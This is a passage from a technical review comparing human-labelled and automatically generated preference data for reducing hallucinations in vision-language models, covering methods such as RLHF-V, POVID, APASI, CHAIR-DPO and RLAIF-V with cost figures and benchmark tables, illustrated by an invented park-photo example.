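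The training loss is DPO with a different way of adding up a response's log-probability:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of tokens in corrected segments, and $\gamma$ is 5. In a response of 80 tokens with 8 in corrected segments, standard DPO would give those 8 tokens a tenth of the total weight. With $\gamma$ = 5, $N$ is 72 + 5 × 8 = 112, and they get 40/112, or 36%.

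Dividing by $N$ prevents longer responses from getting higher scores. It also turns the sum into an average, which keeps the margin between two responses small. The weight on each pair shrinks as the margin grows, so a small margin keeps the weight near one half for longer.

Training took less than an hour on eight A100 chips. *EFUF* (2024), which proposes an alternative that needs fewer resources, reports 8 chip-hours for this training, compared with about 20 for the method of Sun and colleagues. The table gives the share of responses with a hallucination, except in the second row, which gives the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image.

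| Benchmark | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| Object HalBench, object mentions | 24.5% | 7.5% |
| MHumanEval, any kind | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| MHumanEval, objects | 33.6% | 21.9% |
| MHumanEval, positions | 16.4% | 7.5% |
| MHumanEval, numbers | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, human judges | 68.8% | 52.1% |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell by three quarters. On MHumanEval, where people look for every kind of error, the overall rate fell by about a quarter, and half of that drop came from supervised fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract is for object hallucinations on MHumanEval. People still found a hallucination in more than half of the trained model's responses.

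The special loss seems to matter less than the corrections. Standard DPO on the same pairs gave an overall rate of 57.5% on MHumanEval, compared with 55.5% for the weighted version, a difference of three responses out of 146. Such a small difference is not surprising, because much of the wording shared by the two responses in a corrected pair cancels in standard DPO.

Yu and colleagues also trained on 2,200 of the rankings that Sun and colleagues had collected. On MHumanEval, 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate about as much as all 2,200 rankings. Yu and colleagues credit the form of the label, but some of the elevenfold difference in labels needed may come from which model wrote the responses. The corrections were to Muffin's own responses, while the rankings compared responses from a version of LLaVA, which makes them off-policy for Muffin. A fairer test would compare the corrections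 with human rankings of pairs of Muffin's responses.

The RLHF-V paper also tests whether the corrections taught the model to rely less on what usually appears in a scene. For each of four scenes, such as a street or a kitchen, it takes the ten most common objects and measures how often a model hallucinated them, first across all images and then in images of that scene. On average, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 9.2 percentage points higher in the matching scene, while RLHF-V's was only 1.7 points higher. But RLHF-V hallucinated these objects far less in every setting, and in proportion to their starting points, both models' rates rose by a little over 40%. By this measure, the scene influenced RLHF-V as much as it influenced LLaVA-1.5.

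RLHF-V may also have described less. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* that it covered 46.1% of the annotated objects on AMBER, against 51.0% for LLaVA-1.5. They give no figure for Muffin, its base model, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the preference training.

### Ranking on a large scale: MM-RLHF

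*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the largest human-labelled set by 2025, was much bigger than earlier ones. More than 50 annotators and 8 experts worked for two months on responses to about 30,000 questions. Roughly 24,000 of these concern images, 4,000 video and 2,000 safety. The responses came from some of the strongest models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Annotators scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the responses to each question, and gave reasons. If all the responses were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct answer. If all were equally good, they added errors to one to create a rejected response. Pairing every two responses with different ranks gives about 120,000 pairs, or four per question.

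A long question about an image took more than 8 minutes on average, although an appendix to the same paper gives the average as 6. At 8 minutes each, the 9,575 long image questions alone would take nearly 1,300 hours.

Zhang and colleagues trained three open models from 2024 on the full set, using a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner. The effect on hallucination was small:

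| Model | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (1B) | 55.2% → 55.4% | 38.7% → 37.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B) | 49.0% → 46.3% | 42.7% → 42.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 38.5% → 38.5% | 44.0% → 41.7% |

The labels did improve conversation and safety. The 7B model's win rate against other models on WildVision, a test of conversation, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%, and its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. Its MMHal-Bench score also rose, from 3.22 to 4.08, but its hallucination rate on the same questions did not change. LLaVA-RLHF showed the same pattern.

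The 7B model still hallucinated an object in more than 40% of its descriptions, so it had clear room to improve. One likely reason for the small effect is that faithfulness was only one of three criteria, and strong models may differ more often in helpfulness than in accuracy. Another is that the responses came mostly from much larger models. A small model may rarely make the mistakes in the rejected responses and may be unable to detect the details in the preferred ones.

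The annotators' written reasons helped make the reward model more accurate. When trained on the rankings alone, it matched the human choice on 75% of 170 held-out pairs. Training it to write out the annotators' reasons before scoring raised this to 79%, and accuracy rose to 85% when GPT-4o expanded those reasons before training. The test is small, but it suggests that rankings alone leave out much of what annotators noticed.

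### Labour per item, and what each label tells the model

Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison, the only price from an actual collection of hallucination labels. Xiao and colleagues use the same rate to estimate that 16,000 human labels would cost $4,800, and they assume each label takes at least 20 seconds.

For text-only models, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that each comparison costs 67 cents, based on a commercial rate of 11 cents per 50 words and about 304 words of reading. At that rate, comparing two responses of 64 words, the average length in RLHF-V, would cost 28 cents. This roughly agrees with the 30-cent figure, though the commercial rate doesn't include time for studying an image.

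These prices pay for only a quick judgement. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, 30 cents covers 72 seconds of work. The 8 minutes per question that Zhang and colleagues report would cost $2, or about 50 cents per pair if long questions also yield four pairs each. Careful ranking of several responses, with scores and reasons, may therefore cost less than twice as much per pair as a quick comparison of two.

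Marking errors can take no longer than ranking responses. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), both tasks took about 6 minutes per sample for long, text-only answers. This makes sense because an annotator ranking two responses also has to find the errors in both to decide which has fewer.

Correcting must take somewhat longer than marking, since the annotator also has to work out what the image shows. Yu and colleagues report neither a price nor a time.

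| Form of label | Published labour or price | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 30 cents per pair (Sun and colleagues); over 8 minutes per long question, with scores and reasons (Zhang and colleagues) | Which whole response is better |
| Span marking | About 6 minutes per long text answer, the same as ranking | Which phrases are wrong |
| Correction | None | Which phrases are wrong, and what to say instead |

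A ranking of two responses has only two possible outcomes, however long the responses are. Marking a response gives a separate judgement on each segment, and correcting it also supplies accurate wording close to what the model would have written itself. If the result of Yu and colleagues held exactly, 200 corrections would be worth 2,200 rankings. At 30 cents per ranking, corrections would then be cheaper at any price below $3.30 each. An annotator paid $15 an hour could spend 13 minutes on each response for that price, and correcting two or three phrases in a 64-word description should take much less. Even if half of the advantage came from using the model's own responses, the annotator would still have more than 6 minutes.

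The reliability of the labels is harder to judge. Yu and colleagues argue for corrections largely because, they say, annotators usually cannot agree on an overall ranking when each response has its own strengths and flaws. But they do not report how often two annotators agreed on rankings or corrections, and neither do Sun and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. The 85% qualifying score for M-HalDetect measures agreement with reference answers on practice tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often two annotators would mark the same phrase in a new description.

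## How are preference pairs made without human annotators?

Making a preference pair automatically requires some way to tell which of two responses describes the image more accurately. Some methods add errors to an answer assumed to be correct, and some correct the model's own response. Others collect several responses to one prompt and have another model score them.

The invented park photograph from the CHAIR example can illustrate all of these. It shows a man on a bench with his dog and a red bicycle behind him, along with a backpack, a bottle, a car and an umbrella. The model in training writes:

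"A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A blue bicycle stands behind him, and a frisbee lies on the grass."

The colour is wrong and there is no frisbee. Some methods also need a trusted answer from an existing dataset. Suppose it reads:

"A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A red bicycle stands behind him."

### Adding errors to a trusted answer

POVID (2024) uses the trusted answer as the preferred response and has GPT-4V write a version with errors as the rejected one. As Amirloo and colleagues describe it, the 17,000 trusted answers are a random selection from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. In captions, GPT-4V adds errors such as wrong attributes and relations. In answers that involve reasoning, it adds a hallucination and builds faulty reasoning on it. For the park, GPT-4V might change two details:

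- Preferred: "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A red bicycle stands behind him."
- Rejected: "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A green bicycle stands in front of him."

The trusted answers may contain guesses, because GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the images. If an answer wrongly mentioned a frisbee, GPT-4V might well leave it in both responses, and DPO would then do little to discourage the error.

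Amirloo and colleagues built a similar dataset with text-only GPT-4, which they prompted to add errors that a person could not spot without looking at the image. When they used a less capable model to add the errors, or put obvious tags in the rejected responses, the trained model performed worse. This is likely because it could identify the rejected responses from the text alone, and so lower the loss without using the image.

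HALVA (2025) also uses a proprietary model to write hallucinated versions of correct answers, but it does not train with DPO. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025), HALVA penalises only the hallucinated phrases. In the park example, those would be "green" and "in front of".

### Letting the model make its own errors

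The errors that GPT-4V invents may not be the ones the model in training tends to make. Amirloo and colleagues therefore have the model complete parts of the trusted answer while almost all of the image is hidden from it. With so little visual information, the model fills in details that are common in its training text. They call the method bias-driven hallucination sampling, and it works as follows:

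1. Split the trusted answer into sentences and cut each sentence at a random point.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each image token, and mask the token if the number is below 0.99. Out of 1,000 image tokens, about 10 remain available.
3. For each sentence, give the model the prompt, the trusted sentences that come before it and the first part of the sentence itself. The model continues until the first full stop.
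4. Join the completed sentences to form the rejected response.

| Kept from the trusted answer | Trusted ending | Ending with the image masked |
|---|---|---|
| A man sits on a bench | beside his dog. | reading a newspaper. |
| A red bicycle | stands behind him. | leans against a tree. |

The rejected response is now "A man sits on a bench reading a newspaper. A red bicycle leans against a tree." The trusted answer is the preferred response.

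When the model completes the second sentence, its input contains the trusted first sentence, not the one about the newspaper. This stops errors from accumulating and keeps the two responses similar in structure. The model can also complete all the sentences in parallel. Because the responses share their openings, most of the difference in the DPO loss comes from the endings.

If the cut falls near the end of a sentence, the model may reproduce the trusted ending. A small text model therefore measures how similar the two responses are in meaning. If the score is above 0.97 out of 1, the procedure starts again with new cuts and a new mask. After four failed attempts, the model writes a whole response without the trusted text, with the image still masked. In a test on 5,000 of POVID's trusted answers, about 74% of the responses passed on the first attempt and more than 90% within four.

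For answers that begin with "yes" or "no", the program swaps the word for its opposite half of the time. Even with the entire image masked, 7% of the final responses were too similar to the trusted ones. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that these answers were easy to guess, or that the model had memorised them, since the images came from its training data.

The similarity check cannot distinguish an error from a different true statement. If the model ended the first sentence with "with a backpack at his feet", the check would accept it, and DPO would make an accurate detail less likely. In a variant that used noisy images instead of masking, more than 99% of responses passed the check, but mostly because they described the picture as blurry.

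APASI, from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, needs no trusted answer at all. The preferred response is whatever the model writes about the image. To make the rejected one, the method replaces some of its sentences:

1. A program extracts the objects from all of the model's captions and counts how often each two appear together.
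2. It selects the sentences to replace, by default 20% of them. In a caption of $L$ sentences, sentence $k$ has a weight of $1 + (k-1)/L$. The last sentence of five is therefore 1.8 times as likely to be picked as the first.
3. It looks up an object that often appears alongside those in the remaining sentences but that the caption does not mention. For the park, this might be a ball. The program starts a new sentence with "A ball appears".
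4. The model completes that sentence from the text alone, without the image.

These steps imitate three known patterns: models hallucinate objects that usually appear together, rely too much on the preceding text, and make more errors late in a response. If the program picks the second sentence, the pair is:

- Preferred: "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A blue bicycle stands behind him, and a frisbee lies on the grass."
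- Rejected: "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A ball appears near the dog's front paws."

This pair rewards the model for mentioning the blue bicycle and the frisbee. Lu and colleagues accept that preferred responses may contain hallucinations, and rely on the rejected ones containing more. That should usually hold, but the method doesn't check it against the image. The program only checks that the new object is missing from the caption, so it could have inserted a car, even though there is one in the photograph.

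Lu and colleagues' process can also run for three rounds, each time with captions from the newly trained model. The share of replaced sentences falls from 60% to 40% to 20% over the rounds, which makes the two responses harder to tell apart.

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, add three more ways to provoke errors. Their preferred responses are mostly captions that GPT-4V wrote for an earlier dataset, and the model in training produces the rejected ones:

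- To imitate poor use of the image, they keep only the 500 image tokens that receive the least attention. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens per image, so this removes the 76 most important ones. The model might then miss the dog and write "A man sits alone on a bench."
- To imitate errors in long responses, they delete the last two sentences of a caption of more than 300 tokens and have the model continue from there, three times in a row. A hint in the prompt encourages it to add detail, because otherwise it tends to stop early. After the bicycle, it might add a fountain and some children.
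- To imitate conflicts between text and image, GPT-4o-mini writes a false statement, which they place before the question. With "The man has brought his cat" in front of the prompt, the model might describe a cat on the bench. The preferred response to the same misleading prompt describes the dog.

### Correcting the model's own response

HA-DPO, from *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses errors the model actually makes. The model describes a photograph from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images annotated with an average of 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relations each. GPT-4 receives the description and the annotations as text, then corrects any sentence that conflicts with the annotations. In the park example, it would change "blue" to "red" and remove the frisbee.

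This leaves one response in the model's style and another partly in GPT-4's, so DPO may teach the model to prefer the style. When Zhao and colleagues trained on such pairs, the model eventually lost the ability to answer questions and repeated the same word or sentence. They solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both responses:

- Preferred: "A man is seated on a bench with his dog next to him, and a red bicycle is parked behind them."
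- Rejected: "A man is seated on a bench with his dog next to him. A blue bicycle is parked behind them, and there is a frisbee on the lawn."

Three rewrites of each response gave 6,000 pairs from 2,000 images. GPT-4 also turned the descriptions into questions, such as "What colour is the bicycle?", each with one right and one wrong answer. This added about 10,000 pairs.

GPT-4 can only be as accurate as the annotations allow. Zhao and colleagues checked its judgements on about 250 sentences describing 20 images. Of the sentences it flagged as hallucinations, 11% were correct. When people wrote down additional facts about each image, that share fell to 2%. The researchers added these facts only to their evaluation images, so the error rate in the training pairs is probably closer to 11%.

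HSA-DPO, the method of Xiao and colleagues, uses paid models only to train a detector. GPT-4 and GPT-4V check 6,000 image descriptions for hallucinations, and their output is used to train a detector with 40 billion parameters, according to *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A second model, with 34 billion parameters, then rewrites the hallucinated sentences. In the park example, it would replace the sentence about the blue bicycle and the frisbee. The original caption becomes the rejected response, and the rewritten one becomes the preferred response. The paid API is a one-time expense, but the detector and the rewriting model are each several times the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

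Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, have the model rewrite its own caption. They found that GPT-4V's corrections were much less probable under LLaVA-1.5 than the original captions, while LLaVA's own corrections were about as probable. Their method, AVES-DPO, has five steps:

1. Break the caption into objects, attributes and relations.
2. Have two object detectors, YOLO and Grounding DINO, look for each object. If they disagree, two Qwen3-VL models of about 30 billion parameters each examine the image, and their verdict counts only if they agree.
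3. Have the same two Qwen3-VL models check the attributes and relations of the confirmed objects. If one is wrong, search a fixed vocabulary for a correct replacement of the same kind, such as another colour.
4. Give the results to the model in training, which removes or replaces the errors in its caption.
5. Have the model add details that it left out, then check the new caption in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter model gets up to three attempts, after which the method discards the caption.

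For the park, the pair might be:

- Preferred: "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A red bicycle stands behind him, and a backpack lies at his feet."
- Rejected: "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A blue bicycle stands behind him, and a frisbee lies on the grass."

Without step 5, the corrected captions would mostly be shorter than the originals, and the model could learn to write less. Lim and colleagues list the source of feedback as "Self", but the 7-billion-parameter model supplies only the wording. Four other models find the errors, and two of them are more than four times its size.

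### Scoring several responses

VLFeedback has 80,000 items with prompts from nine datasets. According to Amirloo and colleagues, each item has four responses from a pool of 12 models, and GPT-4V grades them. Four responses can form up to six pairs. For the park image, GPT-4V might give 5 to a caption with the red bicycle and 2 to the one with the blue bicycle and the frisbee. The caption that scored 5 would then be the preferred response, and the other would be the rejected one.

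GPT-4V also wrote roughly 37% of the responses, so it often graded its own responses. People often found errors in its descriptions, so it is also a fallible judge of hallucination.

Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-DPO*, replace GPT-4V with CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. Small models from the MobileVLM-v2 family write captions in response to five different prompts. A program discards long captions, because CLIP learned mainly from short ones, and captions with a score below about 28. It then looks for two captions of similar length whose scores differ by more than about 2, and keeps the pair with the largest difference for each image. Two captions of the park might score as follows:

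- Preferred (31.0): "A man on a bench with a dog and a red bicycle."
- Rejected (28.5): "A man on a bench with a dog and a frisbee."

A language model based on Mistral 7B also turns captions into questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Filtering by CLIP score removes vague questions and answers that match the image poorly. The full set contains 750,000 pairs, of which 50,000 are questions.

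CLIP detects some errors much better than others. Ouali and colleagues had GPT-4 add errors to 1,000 good captions and kept the altered versions to which LLaVA-1.5 assigned a higher probability than the originals. CLIP scored the original higher in 83% of cases when the error was an added object, but in 59% for the type of error it handled worst; guessing would give 50%. Requiring a minimum difference in scores probably removes some wrong labels, but many pairs that depend on a colour or a position may still have the worse caption marked as preferred.

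Compagnoni and colleagues use an object detector in their method, CHAIR-DPO. The model in training writes two responses to the same prompt, and a detector called DETR lists the objects in the image. A program then uses that list to compute each response's object-level CHAIR score. The response with the lower score is the preferred one:

- Preferred (0 of 4 objects): "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A blue bicycle stands behind him."
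- Rejected (1 of 5 objects): "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A blue bicycle stands behind him, and a frisbee lies on the grass."

The wrong colour stays in the preferred response because CHAIR does not measure attributes. If two responses differed only in the colour of the bicycle, their scores would tie, and the program discards ties. About 70,000 pairs remained for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The labels also depend on the detector. If DETR failed to detect the backpack, a correct mention of it would count as a hallucination.

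### Counting rejected claims in RLAIF-V

RLAIF-V is designed to get reliable labels from open models. Such models have difficulty judging a whole response. When Yu and colleagues asked one for an overall score, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs. RLAIF-V therefore splits each response into small claims that the labelling model can check one at a time.

The process starts with several responses from the model in training. The image, prompt and sampling settings are the same each time, and only the random seed differs. The responses therefore have a similar style, which reduces the risk that DPO learns a stylistic difference. Suppose that three responses to the park photograph are:

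- A: "A man sits on a bench beside his dog. A blue bicycle stands behind him, and a frisbee lies on the grass."
- B: "A man sits on a bench with his dog. There is a red bicycle behind him and a cat on the grass."
- C: "A man and his dog are on a bench. A red bicycle stands behind them, and there is a backpack by his feet."

A language model splits each response into atomic claims, which can each be checked separately. It leaves out opinions, such as a remark that the scene is peaceful. It then turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to do this, using examples from the 70-billion-parameter version.

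The labelling model receives the image and one question at a time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the labeller is LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 34 billion parameters. The method reads off the probabilities that it assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and rejects the claim if "no" is more probable. For response A, the invented results might be:

| Question | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the man sitting on a bench? | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
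| Is the dog beside the man? | 0.94 | 0.05 | Accepted |
| Is there a bicycle behind the man? | 0.92 | 0.06 | Accepted |
| Is the bicycle blue? | 0.20 | 0.77 | Rejected |
| Is there a frisbee on the grass? | 0.41 | 0.55 | Rejected |

Each response's score is minus the number of rejected claims, so A gets −2. If the labeller rejects only the cat in B and nothing in C, B gets −1 and C gets 0. Any two responses with different scores can form a pair, which gives C over B, C over A and B over A. The method keeps at most two of these pairs, chosen at random. It may therefore keep B over A, even though B mentions a cat that isn't there.

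The score does not reflect the labeller's confidence. The frisbee and the bicycle each count as one rejection, although the labeller's confidence was much lower for the frisbee.

Yu and colleagues also tried dividing the number of rejected claims by the total number of claims. People agreed with 83.3% of the pairs from that version, compared with 96.7% when the method counted rejections. One possible reason is that adding obvious statements to a response lowers its share of rejected claims. All three agreement figures could come from a check of as few as 30 pairs, so the exact values are uncertain, although the gap between 66.7% and 96.7% is large.

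Counting tends to favor short responses, because one that says only "A man sits on a bench" has almost nothing to reject. To offset this, the method removes pairs with very short preferred responses until the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses differ by less than one word. This prevents the model from learning that shorter is better, but it doesn't reward a response for covering more of the image.

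The model then trains on the pairs with DPO, and the updated model generates the responses for the next round. Four rounds of 4,000 prompts each produce at most 32,000 pairs.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 chips, or 384 chip-hours, and training took 6 hours, or 48 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the pairs cost $768, or 2.4 cents each if all 32,000 pass the filters. If only half pass, each costs about 5 cents, still well below the 30 cents that Sun and colleagues paid for a human comparison. Preparing the small Llama model took about another 14 chip-hours.

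Yu and colleagues also applied the method to OmniLMM, a model with 12 billion parameters, which labelled its own responses. This removes the need for a stronger labeller but saves little computing, since data collection took 50 hours and training took 8.

### Remaining costs and hidden human labour

Most of these methods avoid new human labels by using human work from earlier projects, or models trained on that work. The table leaves out the model being trained and the human work that went into proprietary models, whose training data is largely unknown.

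| Method | Pairs | Other models needed | Human work it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 17,000 | GPT-4V (paid) | Captions and object boxes behind LLaVA's fine-tuning answers |
| Bias-driven sampling | 5,000 | Small text-similarity model | Same as POVID |
| APASI | 23,000 or 130,000 | None | Lists of object synonyms |
| HA-DPO | 16,000 | GPT-4 (paid) | Visual Genome annotations |
| AVES-DPO | 5,200 | Two detectors, two Qwen3-VL models | Object boxes used to train the detectors |
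| VLFeedback | 80,000 items | 12 models, including GPT-4V (paid) | Existing datasets of images and questions |
| CLIP-DPO | 750,000 | MobileVLM-v2, CLIP, Mistral 7B | Web captions used to train CLIP |
| CHAIR-DPO | 70,000 | DETR | Object boxes and synonym lists |
| RLAIF-V | Up to 32,000 | LLaVA-NeXT 34B, Llama 3 | Existing datasets of images and questions |

Lim and colleagues list GPT-4V as the source of HALVA's 21,500 examples, but Compagnoni and colleagues list Gemini. HALVA depends on a paid model in either case. Fu and colleagues also used proprietary models to build their pairs, GPT-4V for most of the preferred captions and GPT-4o-mini for the misleading statements.

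The dependence on earlier human work matters most for new kinds of images. HA-DPO needs detailed annotations for every training image, so applying it to medical scans, for example, would mean paying experts to annotate them first. CHAIR-DPO needs no annotations for the new images, but its detector recognises only the 80 object types in COCO. Extending it to other objects would require a detector trained on boxes that people had drawn around those objects. RLAIF-V can process any image, but its labels are useful only if the labelling model interprets that kind of image accurately.

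HA-DPO needs less than 8 chip-hours to train LLaVA-1.5-7B because GPT-4 makes the pairs, for a fee per request. APASI has no such fee, but each round takes about 69 chip-hours (520 minutes on eight V100 chips, an older type than the A100). Making the pairs takes 22 of those chip-hours, far less than in RLAIF-V, partly because no other model has to check the responses.

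## Do generated pairs work as well as human labels?

Generated pairs cost a few cents each, so they would be the obvious choice if they trained a model as well as human labels do. Two studies from 2024 both compare them with the public version of the RLHF-V dataset, which had grown to about 5,700 human-corrected responses. In both studies, pairs built from the trained model's own responses did at least as well as the human corrections, while pairs built in other ways had mixed results. However, the human annotators had corrected other models' responses, so neither study shows how well human labels on the trained model's own responses would work. A third study, from 2025, suggests that using the model's own responses may matter more than who labels them.

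### The same prompts with different responses

Yu and colleagues took the prompts and images from the RLHF-V dataset and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of preference pairs. The human set used the corrections as published. For the generated set, LLaVA-1.5 answered the same prompts, and LLaVA-NeXT judged its responses claim by claim, as in RLAIF-V. The mixed set took its preferred responses from the human corrections and its rejected responses from the generated set.

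| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | AMBER accuracy (yes/no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5% |
| Human correction | Another model's original | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5's own | LLaVA-1.5's own | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1% |
| Human correction | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3% |

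The generated pairs gave the best results on every measure. The mixed set did much worse than the generated set, although Yu and colleagues say its preferred responses were of higher quality. They suspect that the model learned superficial patterns. In the mixed set, one response comes from another model and the other from LLaVA-1.5, so the model can learn to tell them apart by style during DPO. But style can't explain why the human set did no better, because its corrected responses keep most of the original wording.

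Yu and colleagues explain that result by which models generated the responses. None came from LLaVA-1.5. Muffin generated 38.7%, the first LLaVA generated 28.8%, and three other models generated the rest. To check whether these models make similar mistakes, Yu and colleagues compared their scores on the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. The correlation with LLaVA-1.5 was −0.09 for Muffin and −0.08 for the first LLaVA, compared with 0.81 for OmniLMM. This is weak evidence, since each correlation is calculated from eight points, each based on twelve questions. Still, it fits the idea that people had mostly corrected errors that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't make.

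The experiment therefore changes both who judged the responses and which model wrote them. For the original RLHF-V model, people corrected Muffin's own responses, and training on those corrections cut Muffin's rate on the same benchmark by three quarters. That is close to the four-fifths reduction from generated pairs here, and far more than the reduction of about half from human corrections to other models' responses. The comparison is rough because the base models and training differed, but it gives no reason to think that the human judgements were worse.

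On MHumanEval, which covers every kind of error, the full RLAIF-V training lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 67.1% to 44.5%. For OmniLMM, which labelled its own responses, the rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

### How often people agree with machine labels

Yu and colleagues also tested labelling by GPT-4V and by a smaller open model. The table shows how often people agreed with each method and how often LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated after training on the resulting pairs.

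| Labelling method | Human agreement | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B), claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4V's grades in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| OmniLMM (12B), claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B), whole response at once | 66.7% | 53.1% |

These percentages include ties, because a label counted as correct if the preferred response was at least as good as the rejected one. If a third of the pairs were ties, random labels would score 66.7%. LLaVA-NeXT's judgements of whole responses may therefore have been little better than chance. The training result supports this, because the model hallucinated almost as often as it had before training (54.5%).

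Label accuracy doesn't fully explain how well generated pairs work. People agreed slightly more often with GPT-4V's grades in VLFeedback than with OmniLMM's labels, yet the model trained on VLFeedback hallucinated more. VLFeedback's responses come from twelve models, many of them unlike LLaVA-1.5, which may have made its pairs less useful.

In a related test, Amirloo and colleagues at Apple gave LLaVA-1.6 models pairs from the RLHF-V dataset and asked which response was better. The 34-billion-parameter model chose the human correction 93.9% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model 81.9%. A good open model can therefore reproduce most human preferences when one response is a corrected version of the other. None of these tests includes a figure for how often two people agreed, so it is unclear how close the models come to a second human annotator.

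### Human corrections on a stronger base model

Human corrections did better than generated pairs in Apple's main comparison. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of several datasets. They tried a range of training settings and reported the best results for each method.

They also changed how MMHal-Bench is scored. When they compared two models by hand, they disagreed with 21 of the text-only judge's 96 verdicts. Their version, MMHalBench-V, gives GPT-4o the image as well as the text and keeps the same scale. In the table, helpfulness is the score on a version of LLaVA-Bench.

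| Training pairs | MMHalBench-V | Helpfulness | POPE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.85 | 86.4 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V, human corrections | 3.35 | 72.09 | 84.4 | 64.7% |
| VLFeedback, graded by GPT-4V | 3.00 | 83.10 | 86.3 | 68.0% |
| POVID, errors added by GPT-4V | 2.93 | 81.89 | 88.2 | 71.8% |
| Bias-driven sampling | 2.71 | 86.33 | 88.8 | 75.6% |
| VLFeedback's best responses, errors added by GPT-4 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 85.6 | 68.7% |

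Human corrections raised the MMHalBench-V score more than POVID or VLFeedback did, but they lowered helpfulness by almost nine points. Coverage fell too, so the model may have learned to give less detailed answers. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because the untrained model's scores also differ within the paper: 2.75 on MMHalBench-V and 80.85 for helpfulness in this comparison, but 2.71 and 78.96 elsewhere.

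More generated data didn't close the gap with human corrections. Training on all 80,000 items from VLFeedback gave an MMHalBench-V score of 2.99, although helpfulness rose to 90.6. The gap closed when GPT-4 made the rejected responses by adding plausible errors to responses that GPT-4V had ranked highest. The score rose to 3.33, practically the same as with human corrections, and helpfulness rose as well. However, after training on these pairs, the score on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, fell from 43.9 to 38.0, compared with 39.7 after training on human corrections.

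Results for bias-driven sampling, in which the model completes sentences with most of the image masked, depended on the benchmark. It had the best POPE score in the table but did no better than the untrained model on MMHalBench-V. Generating the rejected responses afresh during training raised the MMHalBench-V score to 2.99. POPE tests only whether the model can tell if an object is present, while MMHalBench-V covers counting, attributes, relations and more. The trained model also mentioned more of the objects in each image, which gave it more chances to err in an open-ended answer.

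### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Human corrections did worse than generated pairs in one study but better than POVID and VLFeedback in the other. Much of this disagreement disappears when the model being trained writes the responses in the generated pairs. Amirloo and colleagues also tried online DPO on the RLHF-V prompts, in which LLaVA-1.6-7B wrote new responses during training and LLaVA-1.6-34B chose between them. The MMHalBench-V score was 3.26 with the full set of human corrections and 3.27 with the generated pairs. Helpfulness was 70.58 with the human corrections and 79.66 with the generated pairs, which avoided the loss in quality caused by training on the corrections. Mixing the two kinds of pair gave a score of 3.16 and helpfulness of 78.46, no better than generated pairs alone.

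The prompts seem to account for much of the rest. The same online method and judge led to a score of only 2.94 with POVID's prompts, which come from LLaVA's fine-tuning data and are less varied than those in RLHF-V. The pairs with errors added by GPT-4 also scored higher with varied prompts (3.33) than with prompts from LLaVA's fine-tuning data (2.96). POVID and bias-driven sampling may therefore have scored lower partly because of their questions and images. Varied prompts aren't enough, however, since VLFeedback also has them and its original pairs scored only 3.00.

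Edited pairs carry another risk, whether a person or a model does the editing. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested them on pairs held back from training:

| Reward model trained on | Correct on POVID | Correct on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 24% |
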